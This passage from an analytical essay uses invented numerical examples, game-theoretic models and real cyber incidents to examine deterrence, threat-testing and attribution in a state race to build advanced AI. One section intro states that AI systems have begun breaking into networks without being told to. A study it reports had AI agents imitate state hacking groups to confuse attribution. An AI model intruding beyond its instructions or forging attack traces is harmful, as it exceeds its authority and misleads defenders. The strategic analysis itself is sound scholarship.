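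For AI sabotage, this suggests that a government with secret access may prefer to use it rather than reveal it as a warning, and that confidence may cause as many strikes as fear does. The evidence is indirect because the game had only two states, the targets were nuclear command systems, and no player risked a real war. The danger from an AI project also develops more slowly than a nuclear crisis, so leaders would have more time to doubt whether their access would work.

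### What a test looks like

A leading state can test its rivals by going slightly further than before. Delaney describes how the United States might use "salami-slicing", gradually adding computing capacity and enlarging its training runs so that no single step gives China an obvious reason to intervene. After each step, American officials would watch for warnings, diplomatic protests or signs of intruders. If they saw none, they would take the next step.

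The strike rule helps explain why a rival might not attack even after its threshold is crossed. Suppose a step by the leader raises p from 0.35 to 0.45, just above the rival's threshold of 0.4. Attacking is then better than waiting, but only by 2.5 units (0.5 × 0.45 × 100 − 20). A government that doubts its estimates could easily decide to wait for more evidence. The leader would see no attack, even though the rival had come close to launching one.

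A rival watching the same steps can't easily tell whether the leader is testing or has begun a real bid for dominance.

Rivals can also test the leader by breaking into its laboratories. An intruder may want to learn how advanced the project is, to find out how quickly the defenders notice and how angrily their government responds, or to prepare an attack. All three would look the same to the defenders, who would see someone exploring the system that controls the cooling.

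American officials have faced this problem outside AI. In February 2024, they said that a Chinese hacking group known as Volt Typhoon had entered the networks of American energy, water and transport operators. They concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis, partly because the networks held little worth spying on. Even if they were right, a government can prepare an attack without having decided to carry it out, and it might want the access mainly as a bargaining threat.

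Limited sabotage is the boldest test. A rival might shut down a data centre's cooling for a day or spoil a few days of training. Hendrycks and Khoja think that if all other communication fails, a state can escalate early to signal that its rival has crossed a line. Delaney expects China to start with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage, which would leave time to negotiate before a war.

The victim of a small attack has to decide whether it was only a warning, the first part of something larger, or a large attack that mostly failed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nine out of ten such incidents are only warnings. The victim loses 100 units if it ignores a real attack, and 8 units each time it reacts to an incident. Ignoring every incident loses an average of 10 units per incident, so the victim does better to react every time, even though it will usually be reacting to a warning.

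### What a government learns from silence

An unanswered provocation is evidence that a threat was a bluff. The evidence is stronger if a state that meant its threat would usually have responded.

Suppose the leader thinks there is a 50% chance that a rival's threat is a bluff. It provokes the rival in some minor way. A bluffing state never answers, and a serious one answers 60% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the chance of a bluff after silence is

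0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 71%.

Now suppose other states could also respond. A serious rival has some reason to leave the job to them, the free-riding problem described earlier, so it answers only 30% of the time. Silence then raises the chance of a bluff to

0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 59%.

The leader could repeat the test. If each answer is independent of the last, its estimate rises as follows.

| Unanswered tests in a row | Serious state answers 60% of the time | Serious state answers 30% of the time |
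|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 59% |
| 2 | 86% | 67% |
| 3 | 94% | 74% |

Whether these differences matter depends on what the leader stands to gain. In the first section's example, racing was worth 30 units more than holding back, and an attack did 100 units of damage. If a rival that isn't bluffing would certainly attack a full bid for superintelligence, the leader should race only when the chance of a bluff exceeds 70%. One unanswered test is just enough to pass that threshold when only the rival could respond, but the leader needs three when other states might respond too.

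The leader also has to consider all its rivals at once. Suppose there are three, each with an independent 50% chance of bluffing, and an attack by any one of them does the full 100 units of damage. The leader should race only if it is more than 70% sure that all three are bluffing. If states that aren't bluffing answer a test 30% of the time, the leader needs six unanswered tests to become that sure.

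A leader in a hurry might prefer one bold test to six small ones. If a larger provocation were alarming enough that a serious rival would respond 60% of the time even with other rivals present, silence would be as informative as it was with a single rival. But a larger provocation also looks more like a real bid for dominance, so the first response could be a full attack.

Silence from several rivals can be stronger evidence of a bluff than silence from one. Suppose the three rivals coordinate their policies, so that all are serious or all are bluffing, but each, if serious, still answers independently 30% of the time. Silence from all three then raises the chance of a bluff to 74%, slightly more than the 71% after silence from one rival that would answer 60% of the time if serious. Silence is hardest to interpret when the rivals have different interests, as the United States' potential saboteurs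 do.

### Answering one challenger in front of others

A government may respond to a test more harshly than the test deserves because other states are watching. The economist Reinhard Selten described a version of this problem in 1978. In his example, a chain store has branches in twenty towns, and in one town after another, a local trader decides whether to open a competing shop. The chain can respond with a price war, which hurts both businesses, or share the market.

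A few early price wars seem a sensible way to frighten off the other traders. But in the twentieth and last town there is nobody left to frighten, so the chain shares the market. Everyone can foresee this, so a price war in the nineteenth town would frighten nobody either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town. Selten accepted the logic but found it hard to believe that a sensible chain store would share the market in every town.

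David Kreps and Robert Wilson showed in 1982 that the result changes if the traders think there is even a small chance that the chain prefers a price war. A chain that doesn't prefer one can then imitate a chain that does.

In an AI race, the chain store could be a leading state that threatens to retaliate for sabotage. Suppose a saboteur gains 1 unit if the leader lets an attack pass and loses 1 if it retaliates. A lone saboteur holds back only if it thinks the leader is more than 50% likely to be serious about retaliating.

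With two potential saboteurs acting in turn, a 25% chance that the leader is serious about retaliating is enough to make the first one hesitate. A bluffing leader can retaliate against the first saboteur one third of the time. The first saboteur then faces a 50% chance of retaliation (25% from a serious leader, plus a third of the 75% chance that the leader is bluffing), so it gains nothing on average by attacking. If the leader does retaliate, the chance that it is serious rises to 50%, so the second saboteur gains nothing on average either. Each additional saboteur halves the required chance that the leader is serious, to about 3% with five saboteurs and about 0.1% with ten.

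This logic strengthens the leader's threat to retaliate more than it strengthens its rivals' threats of sabotage. The leader may face half a dozen potential saboteurs, so it has a reason to punish the first in order to deter the rest. A saboteur usually has only one or two racing states to deter, and it can hope that another state will act instead. A government that probes the leader's network to see how the leader reacts could therefore provoke retaliation meant mainly to deter other states.

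Retaliation deters other states only if they see it. A secret cyberattack may punish the first saboteur, but the other states learn nothing from it. If the leading state retaliates openly, it gives up some of its secrecy and makes it harder for the saboteur to back down without embarrassment.

### Evidence that reputation matters

The political scientist Barbara Walter found similar behaviour in governments facing separatist movements. A government with many ethnic groups that might demand independence is less likely to compromise with the first group that does, especially if others might later claim valuable land. She also found that groups are more likely to challenge a government that has already given way to another.

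Walter and Dustin Tingley then tested the theory in the laboratory, with paid volunteers playing a game much like Selten's. Players generally tried to build reputations and generally benefited from doing so. But some did not respond to the number of future challengers as the model predicted.

Reputation is especially likely to matter to separatist groups, because they live under one government and can watch it for decades. Whether it matters between states is more disputed. Jonathan Mercer, who studied crises before the First World War, argued that governments rarely gain a reputation for weakness among their enemies, who tend to attribute a retreat to circumstances. Daryl Press concluded from the crises of the 1930s and the Cold War that leaders judged a threat by the other side's current power and interests and paid little attention to whether it had kept its word before.

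Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo replied in 2015 that studying only crises misses part of the effect of reputation. Other states may never challenge one with a strong reputation, so there is no crisis to study. In a larger set of disputes, they found that countries which had backed down were more likely to face later challenges. This is a correlation, and countries that back down may be weaker in ways that also attract challengers. But the finding weakens the claim that past behaviour is irrelevant.

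For AI sabotage, current interests may at first matter more than past behaviour, because there is almost no record to consult. No government is known to have sabotaged a rival's AI project to prevent superintelligence, so the first public test of a threat could have an outsized effect on what everyone expects.

### How unofficial threats sound abroad

Governments also judge one another's resolve from what people outside government say. On 27 August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI*, which considers how American competition with China might change if artificial general intelligence (AGI) were near or already existed. AGI means AI that can match human performance on a wide variety of tasks. The report does not assume that the first state to build AGI would automatically dominate the other.

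A report whose lead author is Jacob Stokes, a former White House official, makes nine recommendations. One is that the United States hold an exercise to work out when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Another is to create diplomatic channels with China. According to Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, Stokes also suggests that a state that has fallen behind could sabotage the leading state's systems physically or by cyberattack, and that a cyberattack "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes him calling missile and bomb attacks the "most dangerous" option.

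Most of these qualifications disappeared as the story spread. TechRadar's headline presented the discussion as an instruction to bomb. The OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, described strikes as the think tank's proposal.

In China, the state-run newspaper Global Times said that talk of using force against civilian infrastructure was "indistinguishable from terrorism". It argued that the report had close ties to the US government because Kurt Campbell, later a senior White House official, had helped to found CNAS, and Stokes had worked in the White House. It warned that some of the report's ideas could become government policy, but acknowledged that Stokes had conceded the danger of military escalation.

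CNAS does not speak for the US government, but the newspaper's suspicion is not absurd. American think tanks often employ former and future officials, and an administration that wanted to float a threat without committing itself might be glad to have a think tank do it. A Chinese official who reads the report can't rule this out. Officials in Moscow or Pyongyang can't either, and they might wonder whether the same reasoning applies to projects other than China's.

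The episode shows how Global Times, a Chinese newspaper, chose to present the report, not what Chinese leaders believe. The newspaper has its own reasons to make American strategists look reckless, and an indignant article can also show resolve. The greater risk may be to assurance. According to the coverage, Stokes considers preventive strikes before China has AGI. A reader who takes that for American policy learns that the United States might attack China, but not how China could prevent it.

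### Whether states have to test

A state that is unsure whether a threat is a bluff does not have to test it. In the invented example with one rival, a leader that thinks there is a 50% chance of a bluff expects to lose 20 units by racing immediately. It can hold back instead, as America's rivals have done in Hendrycks and Khoja's power grid example.

Testing a threat is worthwhile only if the expected gain exceeds the expected harm from the rival's answer. If the leader tests once and races only if the rival doesn't answer, it gains 1 unit on average before counting that harm. The rival answers 30% of the time, so this plan is worse than holding back if an answer does the leader more than about 3 units of harm. If the leader instead tests twice and races only if the rival answers neither test, it gains 9.4 units on average and faces a 42% chance of an answer. This plan is worthwhile unless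 an answer does more than about 22 units of harm. An ambiguous threat may therefore deter a leader from testing once but not from testing repeatedly, unless an answer would do enough harm.

Governments can also show resolve without waiting for a provocation. A signal is convincing if it requires a sacrifice that a bluffing state would not make. If a serious state would give up as much as 20 units to stop the leading state's project, and a bluffing state only 5, then only the serious state will send a signal that requires giving up 10. A government could expel the leading state's companies, damaging its own economy, or stake its own leaders' reputation on a public commitment. Publishing red lines would tell others where the limit is, but not whether anyone will defend it.

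A state could also send a costly signal by deliberately revealing a way into the leader's network, because it can use that route only once. This would suit a state with several routes much better than a state with one, which would lose its only means of attack.

Delaney argues that gradual escalation can show resolve in the same way, because a state that keeps moving to more severe steps accepts more and more risk. The early steps are the least informative, since a small cyberattack carries so little risk that a state with no intention of going further might try it. If a bluffing state in the earlier example answered a provocation 20% of the time, an answer would still leave a 25% chance that the threat was a bluff. A leader who wanted to be surer would have to provoke the rival again.

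## How doubtful attribution links potential attackers

A government that wants to punish sabotage first has to work out who did it. If it guesses wrong, it punishes an innocent state and the saboteur escapes. The guess is easy when only one rival could have attacked, but when several could have, each can hope that another will be blamed.

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) presents the main formal model of this situation, with one defender and several potential attackers. Its central result is that when attribution is doubtful and one attacker becomes more aggressive, suspicion shifts away from the others, and all of them attack more.

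In this model, states try to deter cyberattacks. The equivalent in an AI race is the leader's threat to retaliate for sabotage. MAIM relies on a different threat, that rivals will sabotage the leader. Poor attribution weakens the leader's threat to retaliate but can strengthen the rivals' threat of sabotage.

### Three kinds of error

Attribution can fail in three ways. In a false alarm, the defender perceives an attack when none took place. In a detection failure, it misses a real attack. In a misidentification, it detects an attack but blames the wrong party.

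Baliga and colleagues give real examples of each. Iran failed to detect the Stuxnet worm for more than a year and blamed faulty parts and incompetent engineers for the damage. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee told the FBI that Russian hackers seemed to be after its voter database, but the intruders were testers whom the party's Michigan branch had hired to imitate Russians.

Misidentifying an attacker has brought a state closer to a military clash. In 1998 the US Department of Defense found intruders in its networks while the United States was preparing for possible military action in Iraq. The attacks came through Abu Dhabi. Investigators first blamed Iraq, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The hackers turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

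### How each side decides

The model has n potential attackers. With probability γ, one of them, picked at random, gets an opportunity to attack and decides whether to take it. Otherwise nobody can attack. The defender then receives a signal, z, which stands for everything it knows about a possible attack, such as the systems affected, the location of the servers and the style of the code. One signal, the null signal, means that everything looks normal. The defender then decides whether to retaliate, and against whom.

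The payoffs are simple:

- A state that attacks gains x, and any state that suffers retaliation loses 1.
- The defender loses K when it suffers an attack.
- Retaliation is worth y to the defender if it hits the guilty state, and y − 1 if it hits an innocent one.

Each attacker knows its own x, the defender knows its own y, and everyone else knows only how likely the different values are. K is larger than y, so the defender would rather avoid an attack than suffer one and punish it. Because y is positive, the defender always wants to punish a state it knows is guilty. Any failure of deterrence in the model therefore comes from doubt about who attacked.

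An attacker compares its gain with the extra retaliation that attacking would bring. Let hᵢ(z) be the chance of signal z if state i attacks, h₀(z) the chance of the same signal if nobody attacks, and rᵢ(z) the chance that the defender retaliates against i after seeing it. State i attacks if its gain is above the cutoff

xᵢ* = Σ [hᵢ(z) − h₀(z)] × rᵢ(z),

where the sum covers all the signals. If a state would face retaliation 50% of the time after attacking, and 10% of the time after holding back because of false alarms, its cutoff is 0.4. A state that expects blame anyway has less to lose by attacking, which is the problem of missing assurance again.

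The defender has to judge how likely each state is to be guilty. Let qᵢ be the chance that state i attacks when it has an opportunity, so that its overall chance of attacking is aᵢ = γqᵢ/n. (The paper's own letters are p for q, s for z and π for h.) By Bayes' rule, the chance that i is guilty after signal z is

βᵢ(z) = aᵢhᵢ(z) / [Σ aⱼhⱼ(z) + (1 − Σ aⱼ)h₀(z)].

The numerator is the chance that i attacked and left this evidence. The denominator is the total chance of seeing this evidence, whether from an attack by any state or from a false alarm.

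Retaliating against i is therefore worth y − (1 − βᵢ(z)) on average, and the defender does it when

y > 1 − βᵢ(z).

A defender with y = 0.25 retaliates against a state only if it is more than 75% sure that state attacked. Its confidence depends partly on technical evidence, through h, and partly on how often it expects each state to attack, through q. Most earlier work on attribution concentrated on the technical evidence, but the link between potential attackers comes from q.

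### Why one aggressor emboldens the others

Suppose state i becomes more aggressive, so qᵢ rises. After any signal except the null one, the defender has more reason to suspect i and less reason to suspect any other state j, so it is less willing to retaliate against j. As a result, j's cutoff falls and j attacks more often too.

In a hypothetical example, states A and B each attack in 5% of their opportunities. The evidence points to the attacker 80% of the time and to the other state 20%, and there are no false alarms. The defender retaliates only if it is at least 75% sure who attacked. When the evidence points to B, there is an 80% chance that B is guilty, so the defender retaliates.

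Then A quadruples its attack rate, to 20% of its opportunities. Evidence against B is now just as likely to come from A's many attacks as from B's few, so the chance that B is guilty falls to 50%. The defender stops retaliating against B, although nothing about B or the quality of the evidence has changed. If B wants to attack whenever it can do so safely, it responds by tripling its own rate to 15%, at which point the defender is again 75% sure that B is guilty.

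B may still suffer more retaliation overall than before, because A's extra attacks give other states more chances to blame B by mistake. But B can't prevent those mistakes by holding back, so its decision whether to attack depends only on what would follow an attack of its own.

For the same reason, a defender can't safely ignore the less aggressive states. If it blamed every attack on A, B could attack without being punished. Baliga and colleagues show that when the evidence is equally good for all attackers, the states most eager to attack still attack most, but the gap between them and the others is smaller than differences in eagerness alone would produce. The most aggressive states hold back somewhat because they are the most likely to be suspected.

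### Why the attacks don't spiral

When one party's aggression encourages another's, a model often has several equilibria. Economists explain crime waves this way. The same town could end up with high or low crime, because crime is worthwhile when so many people commit it that the police can't keep up, but not when so few do that the police catch most of them.

Baliga and colleagues prove that their model has only one equilibrium, because attackers can't all gain cover by becoming more aggressive together. If every attacker doubled its rate of attack, each would be as suspect as before compared with the others, and slightly more suspect overall, because false alarms would explain a smaller share of the evidence.

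The proof is by contradiction. Suppose there were two equilibria, one with more attacks than the other. The state whose attack rate rises by the largest factor must be at least as suspect in the equilibrium with more attacks, so it faces at least as much retaliation there. It then has no reason to attack more often, which contradicts the assumption that its rate rises.

In this model, a new and reckless saboteur in an AI race would embolden the others only up to a definite limit, which is mildly reassuring. A change in the quality of attribution also has a predictable effect in the model, though not necessarily an improvement.

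### When better detection makes things worse

In one of the paper's examples, Iran is the defender and Israel and Saudi Arabia are the potential attackers. The countries are only labels for invented numbers. It is equally likely that Israel can attack, that Saudi Arabia can, or that neither can. Iran never has false alarms, but it misses some attacks and attributes others to the wrong country. The table shows what Iran sees after an attack, both before and after it improves its detection of Israeli attacks.

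| Attack by | Iran sees nothing | Evidence points to Israel | Evidence points to Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, before | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Israel, after | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Saudi Arabia, before and after | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

An attack is worth 1 to Israel with probability 4/5 and is otherwise worth 1/2. It is worth 1 to Saudi Arabia with probability 1/2 and is otherwise worth 1/4. Iran has y = 1/4, so it needs to be more than 75% sure.

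Before the improvement, each country attacks only when an attack is worth 1 to it, so their attack probabilities are 4/5 and 1/2. If the evidence points to Saudi Arabia, Iran can be certain that Saudi Arabia is guilty, because Israeli attacks never produce such evidence. If it points to Israel, the chance that Israel is guilty is 16/21, or about 76%, which is just enough to justify retaliation. Iran therefore retaliates in both cases. Israel faces retaliation for two thirds of its attacks and Saudi Arabia for one third, so neither attacks when its gain is low.

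After the improvement, Iran detects every Israeli attack, but a third of them look Saudi. The consequences unfold in steps:

1. At the old attack rates, evidence pointing to Saudi Arabia now means only a 38% chance that Saudi Arabia is guilty and a 62% chance that Israel is. Iran is not sure enough to punish either.
2. Saudi Arabia no longer faces any retaliation, so it attacks at every opportunity.
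3. More of the evidence pointing to Israel now comes from Saudi attacks. The chance that Israel is guilty in those cases falls from 76% to 62%, so Iran stops retaliating there as well.
4. Israel also attacks at every opportunity.

Both attack probabilities rise to 1, and Iran never retaliates. The overall chance of an attack rises from 43% to 67%, even though Iran misses fewer attacks. Deterrence collapses completely partly because Iran was initially only just confident enough to retaliate. The example shows that better detection can backfire, but not how often it does.

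### Which improvements help

Baliga and colleagues work out more generally which changes reduce attacks. The changes in the top four rows of this table can never increase attacks in the model.

| Change in the defender's information | Effect on attacks |
|---|---|
| It detects more attacks and always identifies those attackers correctly | Helps |
| It misses attacks that it used to detect without enough evidence to punish the attacker | Helps |
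| It has fewer false alarms | Helps |
| It detects more attacks of every kind, with identification as good as before | Helps |
| It detects more attacks, but the newly detected ones are especially hard to identify | Can backfire |
| It gets more precise evidence where the old evidence was already enough for retaliation | Can backfire |

The strangest result is that a defender can benefit from missing an attack, because an attack that it notices but can't attribute makes its evidence against others less clear. In the 1998 case, teenagers breaking into American networks made it harder to be sure of any real Iraqi attack. If the United States had been unable to detect the teenagers, it could have trusted its evidence against Iraq more.

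More precise evidence can increase attacks even when there is only one attacker. Suppose the United States retaliates for some attacks that come from North Korean servers, although a few of these are false alarms. It then discovers a piece of code that only North Korean hackers use. Finding the code makes it certain that North Korea is responsible, but when the code is missing, it doubts evidence that it would once have acted on. In the paper's example, the attack rate rises from 1/4 to 1/3, because the extra certainty in some cases does not make up for the extra doubt in the rest.

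Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018) reports Baliga's advice to improve detection and identification together. The harmful results also depend on attackers knowing roughly what the defender can see. An improvement kept entirely secret can only help the defender, but it does nothing to discourage attacks.

In the model, giving the defender a more destructive way to retaliate always reduces attacks, while giving it a milder one can increase them, because a defender that is unsure who attacked may choose the milder response. This is a narrow argument for threatening heavy retaliation. It leaves out the danger of making nuclear threats routine, as Baliga and colleagues acknowledge, and it leaves out any reply from the state that suffers the retaliation.

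### Promising retaliation in advance

So far the defender has decided how to respond only after seeing the evidence, but it could commit beforehand, for instance by publishing a doctrine that its commanders must follow. Baliga and colleagues find that the best such commitment makes every attacker attack less, or at least no more. The defender commits to some retaliation that it would regret afterwards, because the threat prevents attacks.

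But the best doctrine is not to retaliate more after every attack. In the paper's example, a single attacker has an opportunity half the time. Strong evidence appears after half of all attacks, and a sixth of the time when there was no attack. Weak evidence appears a third of the time in either case. Without a commitment, the defender retaliates half the time after either kind of evidence, and this isn't enough to stop the attacker from using every opportunity. With the best commitment, the defender ignores weak evidence and retaliates three quarters of the time after strong evidence. The attacker then uses only half its opportunities. (The paper gives its attack rate as a quarter, which also counts the times when it has no opportunity.)

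When deterrence works, there are fewer real attacks, so false alarms make up a larger share of the evidence. In the example, the share of retaliation that hits an innocent state rises from 38% to 50%, although total mistaken retaliation falls. A defender that keeps to its doctrine then has to punish a state that is as likely to be innocent as guilty.

The result also affects which states to threaten. In 2018 the US Department of Defense adopted a cyber strategy that focused on China and Russia. In MIT News' *A better kind of cybersecurity strategy*, Wolitzky warns that reflexively blaming those two would let North Korea and Iran attack with impunity. Baliga and colleagues would direct extra retaliation at the states that are easiest to deter, meaning those whose attacks are easy to identify or that are close to deciding against attacking. These are not necessarily the most aggressive states,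 because an extra threat would do little to stop a government that would sabotage an AI project whatever the punishment.

### Posing as another state

A state can also mount a false flag attack, which it makes look like the work of another party. Baliga and colleagues model this by letting one attacker imitate any of the others. They find that, other things equal, the best states to imitate are aggressive, easy to detect, easy to identify and easy to copy.

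Forged traces are most convincing when they imitate a state whose real attacks are easy to identify. If that state's attacks nearly always leave its usual traces, a defender who finds those traces has good reason to blame it. A reputation for hacking can also protect a state, because the state can say that somebody else forged the evidence. Baliga and colleagues think this helps explain why the United States has been reluctant to retaliate for attacks that it traced to China.

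The best-documented false flag is the attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. It shut down display monitors and Wi-Fi and took the Olympic website offline around the time of the opening ceremony on 9 February, according to Kaspersky's *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry*. Five days later, Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018) reported that similarities to other hackers' code gave many leads but did not establish who was responsible. The mixture of similarities suggested that somebody was trying to confuse investigators.

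The most specific clue pointed to Lazarus, a North Korean group. The malicious program's header, a hidden record of the software used to build the program, matched Lazarus's earlier work. But Kaspersky, a Russian security company, found that the header did not fit the rest of the program and concluded that the attackers had deliberately copied it.

By late February, American officials had told the Washington Post that Russian military intelligence, the GRU, was responsible and had used North Korean internet addresses. In March, Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* still called attribution an open question, although it had found methods that a Russian-speaking group had used before. American prosecutors did not charge six GRU officers over this and other attacks until October 2020, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020). Britain's National Cyber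 Security Centre also blamed the GRU, with "high confidence", according to Silicon UK's *US DoJ Charges Six Russian GRU Officers For Cyberattacks*. No court has tested the American allegations.

Official suspicion thus took about two weeks to become public, and formal charges took 32 months. A government that found its AI project under attack might have to choose a response within days, long before it could convince others that it had identified the attacker.

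Russia's choice of North Korea as a scapegoat fits the model well, because North Korea already had a reputation for destructive attacks, including one on Sony Pictures. The case is weaker evidence that such cover makes states attack more. Russia had a strong motive, because the Olympic authorities had banned its athletes from competing under the Russian flag, and it might have attacked without anyone to blame. The failure of this false flag also doesn't show that most fail, because historians of cyber conflict would record a successful one as an attack by the state that got the blame.

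A case involving an AI developer would be more useful, and DeepSeek is the obvious candidate. On 27 January 2025, days after releasing R1, the Chinese company said that large-scale malicious attacks had forced it to limit new registrations. QiAnXin, a Chinese security company, said that attacks had come from internet addresses in the United States. The episode suggests how readily people name a suspect, but this evidence is too weak to support a claim of state sabotage. Attackers routinely use machines in other countries, as both the Abu Dhabi and Pyeongchang cases show. New users were also flocking to DeepSeek that week, so it is hard to separate the effects of an attack from those of sudden popularity. The reported trouble also affected a public service, not the training of a model.

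### What AI does to attribution

Investigators identify hackers partly by their habits, such as the tools they prefer and the order in which they do things. AI could make those habits less revealing. Lohn points out that if Russian and Chinese hackers use the same AI to write their attack code, the code is weaker evidence of which group is responsible. Either group could also tell the AI to imitate a third country's hackers.

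Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of imitation in *Synthetic APTs*. An APT, or advanced persistent threat, is a skilled hacking group, usually backed by a government. The researchers told AI agents to behave like five such groups linked to Russia, China and North Korea, and ran them on simulated networks. When the agents got deep into a network, 55% to 80% of the techniques they used, depending on the group, appeared in public descriptions of the group they were imitating. Early in an attack, the agents all behaved much alike, whichever group they were imitating.

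The paper draws two conclusions from this that are in some tension: that investigators could mistake the imitations for the real groups, and that the agents' behaviour was too generic to tell one group from another. A convincing imitation leads the defender to blame a particular innocent state, while generic behaviour leaves it with nobody in particular to blame. The evidence for convincing imitation is weaker, because many groups use common techniques, so even a generic attack will match much of what is on record about any of them.

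These results also may not generalise far. Balassone and colleagues ran 20 trials, all with one AI model as the attacker, and most of the team work for a company that develops such agents. The agents did not do several things that real groups do, such as using custom malware and covering their tracks.

If technical traces became useless, the defender would have to rely on reputation alone. As an invented example, suppose three states attack in 20%, 5% and 5% of their opportunities and all leave the same traces. After any attack, there is a 67% chance that the most aggressive state did it. A defender that needs to be 75% sure before retaliating would therefore never retaliate. If it needed to be only 60% sure, it would always retaliate against the most aggressive state, which would be innocent a third of the time, and the other two could attack without facing retaliation.

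Lohn notes, however, that many clues besides technique would survive even in a fully automated attack, including motives, the ownership of the servers involved and the communications of the people who ordered it. An attacker that uses a company's AI model over the internet may leave records with that company, though one that runs a downloaded model on its own machines does not. AI could help investigators combine evidence from more sources and reach a conclusion in time to act on it, instead of months or years later.

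Neither Lohn's analysis nor the trials settle whether AI will make attribution harder overall. The model of Baliga and colleagues suggests that if AI helps defenders notice many more intrusions but doesn't help them tell the intruders apart, they could end up like Iran in the example, seeing more attacks and punishing fewer.

### Applying the model to AI sabotage

In an AI race, the state with the strongest motive for sabotage is the natural suspect. If somebody sabotaged a leading American project, suspicion would probably fall first on China, which has the most to gain from overtaking the United States. Russia or North Korea could use that suspicion to conceal their own sabotage, even if China had done nothing suspicious.

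The cover from a more suspect state would affect other states' strike thresholds through C, the expected cost of sabotage. Suppose retaliation would do 40 units of damage to a state, and the state expects to face it half the time, so C = 20. With s = 0.5 and L = 100, as in earlier examples, its threshold is 0.4. If the presence of a more suspect state halves the chance of retaliation, C falls to 10 and the threshold to 0.2. A newly aggressive saboteur can therefore lower the thresholds of other states even if they have not changed.

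This cover can strengthen or weaken the deterrence of racing, depending on how the other states use it. The next table, whose numbers are also invented, adds cover to the earlier example of two careful states and a reckless one that strikes 40% of the time whatever the leader does. The numbers in brackets are each careful state's chance of striking a leader that races, then its chance of striking one that holds back.

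| How the two careful states respond to cover | Attack if the leader races | Attack if it holds back | Margin in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change (10% and 1%) | 51% | 41% | 10 |
| Both chances double (20% and 2%) | 62% | 42% | 19 |
| Both rise by ten points (20% and 11%) | 62% | 52% | 9 |

If the careful states use their anonymity mostly to attack a leader that races, the threat against racing grows and the assurance that a restrained leader will be left alone barely weakens. If they also start attacking a leader that holds back, the leader faces more attacks and has slightly less reason to hold back. Anonymity probably makes the second outcome more likely, because a state that expects no punishment has less need to be sure that its target is dangerous. But a state that cares only about stopping a bid for dominance gains little by attacking a project that isn't making such a bid.

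The model also assumes that attackers don't gain from one another's attacks, which fits countries that each steal secrets for themselves. But when one country sabotages a leading AI project, the project's other rivals gain too. Each may therefore leave the sabotage to others, which works against the emboldening effect.

When state A becomes more aggressive, state B may become more or less willing to attack the leader's project, because A draws suspicion away from B but may also stop the project itself. Suppose B expects to lose 40 units if the project survives, and its own attack would work half the time. If A has a 10% chance of stopping the project, an attack by B saves 18 units on average (half of 40, times the 90% chance that the project is still running). B waits if its expected loss from attacking is 19. If A becomes more aggressive and its chance of stopping the project rises to 40%,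 an attack by B saves only 12 units. B then attacks if A's cover cuts its expected loss from attacking to 10, but still waits if the cover cuts it only to 15. A's aggression should therefore embolden B most when A attacks often but rarely succeeds, since A then attracts suspicion without removing the danger.

The other major gap is that the model has only one defender, which only ever retaliates. In a real race, several states would have projects to protect and might be sabotaging one another's. Baliga and colleagues sketch a case in which B attacks A, and A wrongly blames C and retaliates against it. If C can tell that the new attack came from A, it may strike back, and the two could end up at war even though C had no part in the original attack. If C can't tell who hit it, it may do nothing, in which case poor attribution would have both caused A's mistake and kept the conflict from spreading.

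With AI projects, C would be more likely to find out, because A would probably want others to see its retaliation and be deterred. C would know it was innocent but could not easily prove this to A. It might also suspect that A had invented the accusation as an excuse to sabotage a competitor.

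## Accidents taken for attacks, and attacks that go too far

Large AI projects often fail on their own, and a state that mistakes such a failure for sabotage may retaliate against an innocent state. AI systems have also begun to break into other organisations' networks without being told to. And a state that orders sabotage may cause far more damage than it intended.

### Failures that look like sabotage

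Some processors usually break during a frontier training run. In 2024 Meta reported that its Llama 3 run, on 16,384 processors, had stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused about 78% of the stoppages. Developers have since become better at recovering. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes the Chinese company's three-month run on 9,600 processors, which spent 97% of its time on useful training, so failures took up less than three days.

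A crash that engineers can trace to a faulty chip is unlikely to start a crisis. Silent data corruption is more worrying, because the processor gives wrong results without reporting an error. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma et al., 2025) compared training on healthy machines with training on machines that had this fault. The errors were usually small, but they could leave a model with different final parameters and sometimes caused sudden jumps in its training loss. A state trying to corrupt a rival's model covertly would aim for much the same symptoms.

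How suspicious such symptoms look depends on how likely sabotage seemed beforehand. In an invented example, a slump is an unexplained drop in a model's performance during training. It follows sabotage 90% of the time, and in a month without sabotage it occurs 5% of the time. If the chance of sabotage in any month is 1%, the chance that a slump is due to sabotage is

(0.9 × 0.01)/(0.9 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) = 15%.

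If more states become capable of sabotage and the monthly chance of it rises to 5%, the same slump is 49% likely to be sabotage. A government that retaliates against its main suspect once it is 40% sure of sabotage would ignore every slump at the lower monthly chance and respond to every slump at 5%, although about half of those would be accidents. The chance that it retaliates for an accident at least once in a year would rise from zero to 44%.

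The same thing happens if the government merely believes that the danger has grown. If the true monthly chance of sabotage is still 1% but officials think it is 5%, they retaliate after every slump, and 85% of the slumps are accidents.

Having more suspects can also make a government less likely to retaliate. If there is a 49% chance that the slump was sabotage, and five states are equally likely to be responsible, each is only about 10% likely to be guilty, which is a poor basis for punishing any of them. The danger of mistaken retaliation is greatest when several states could have caused the slump but one has a much stronger motive or a worse reputation than the others.

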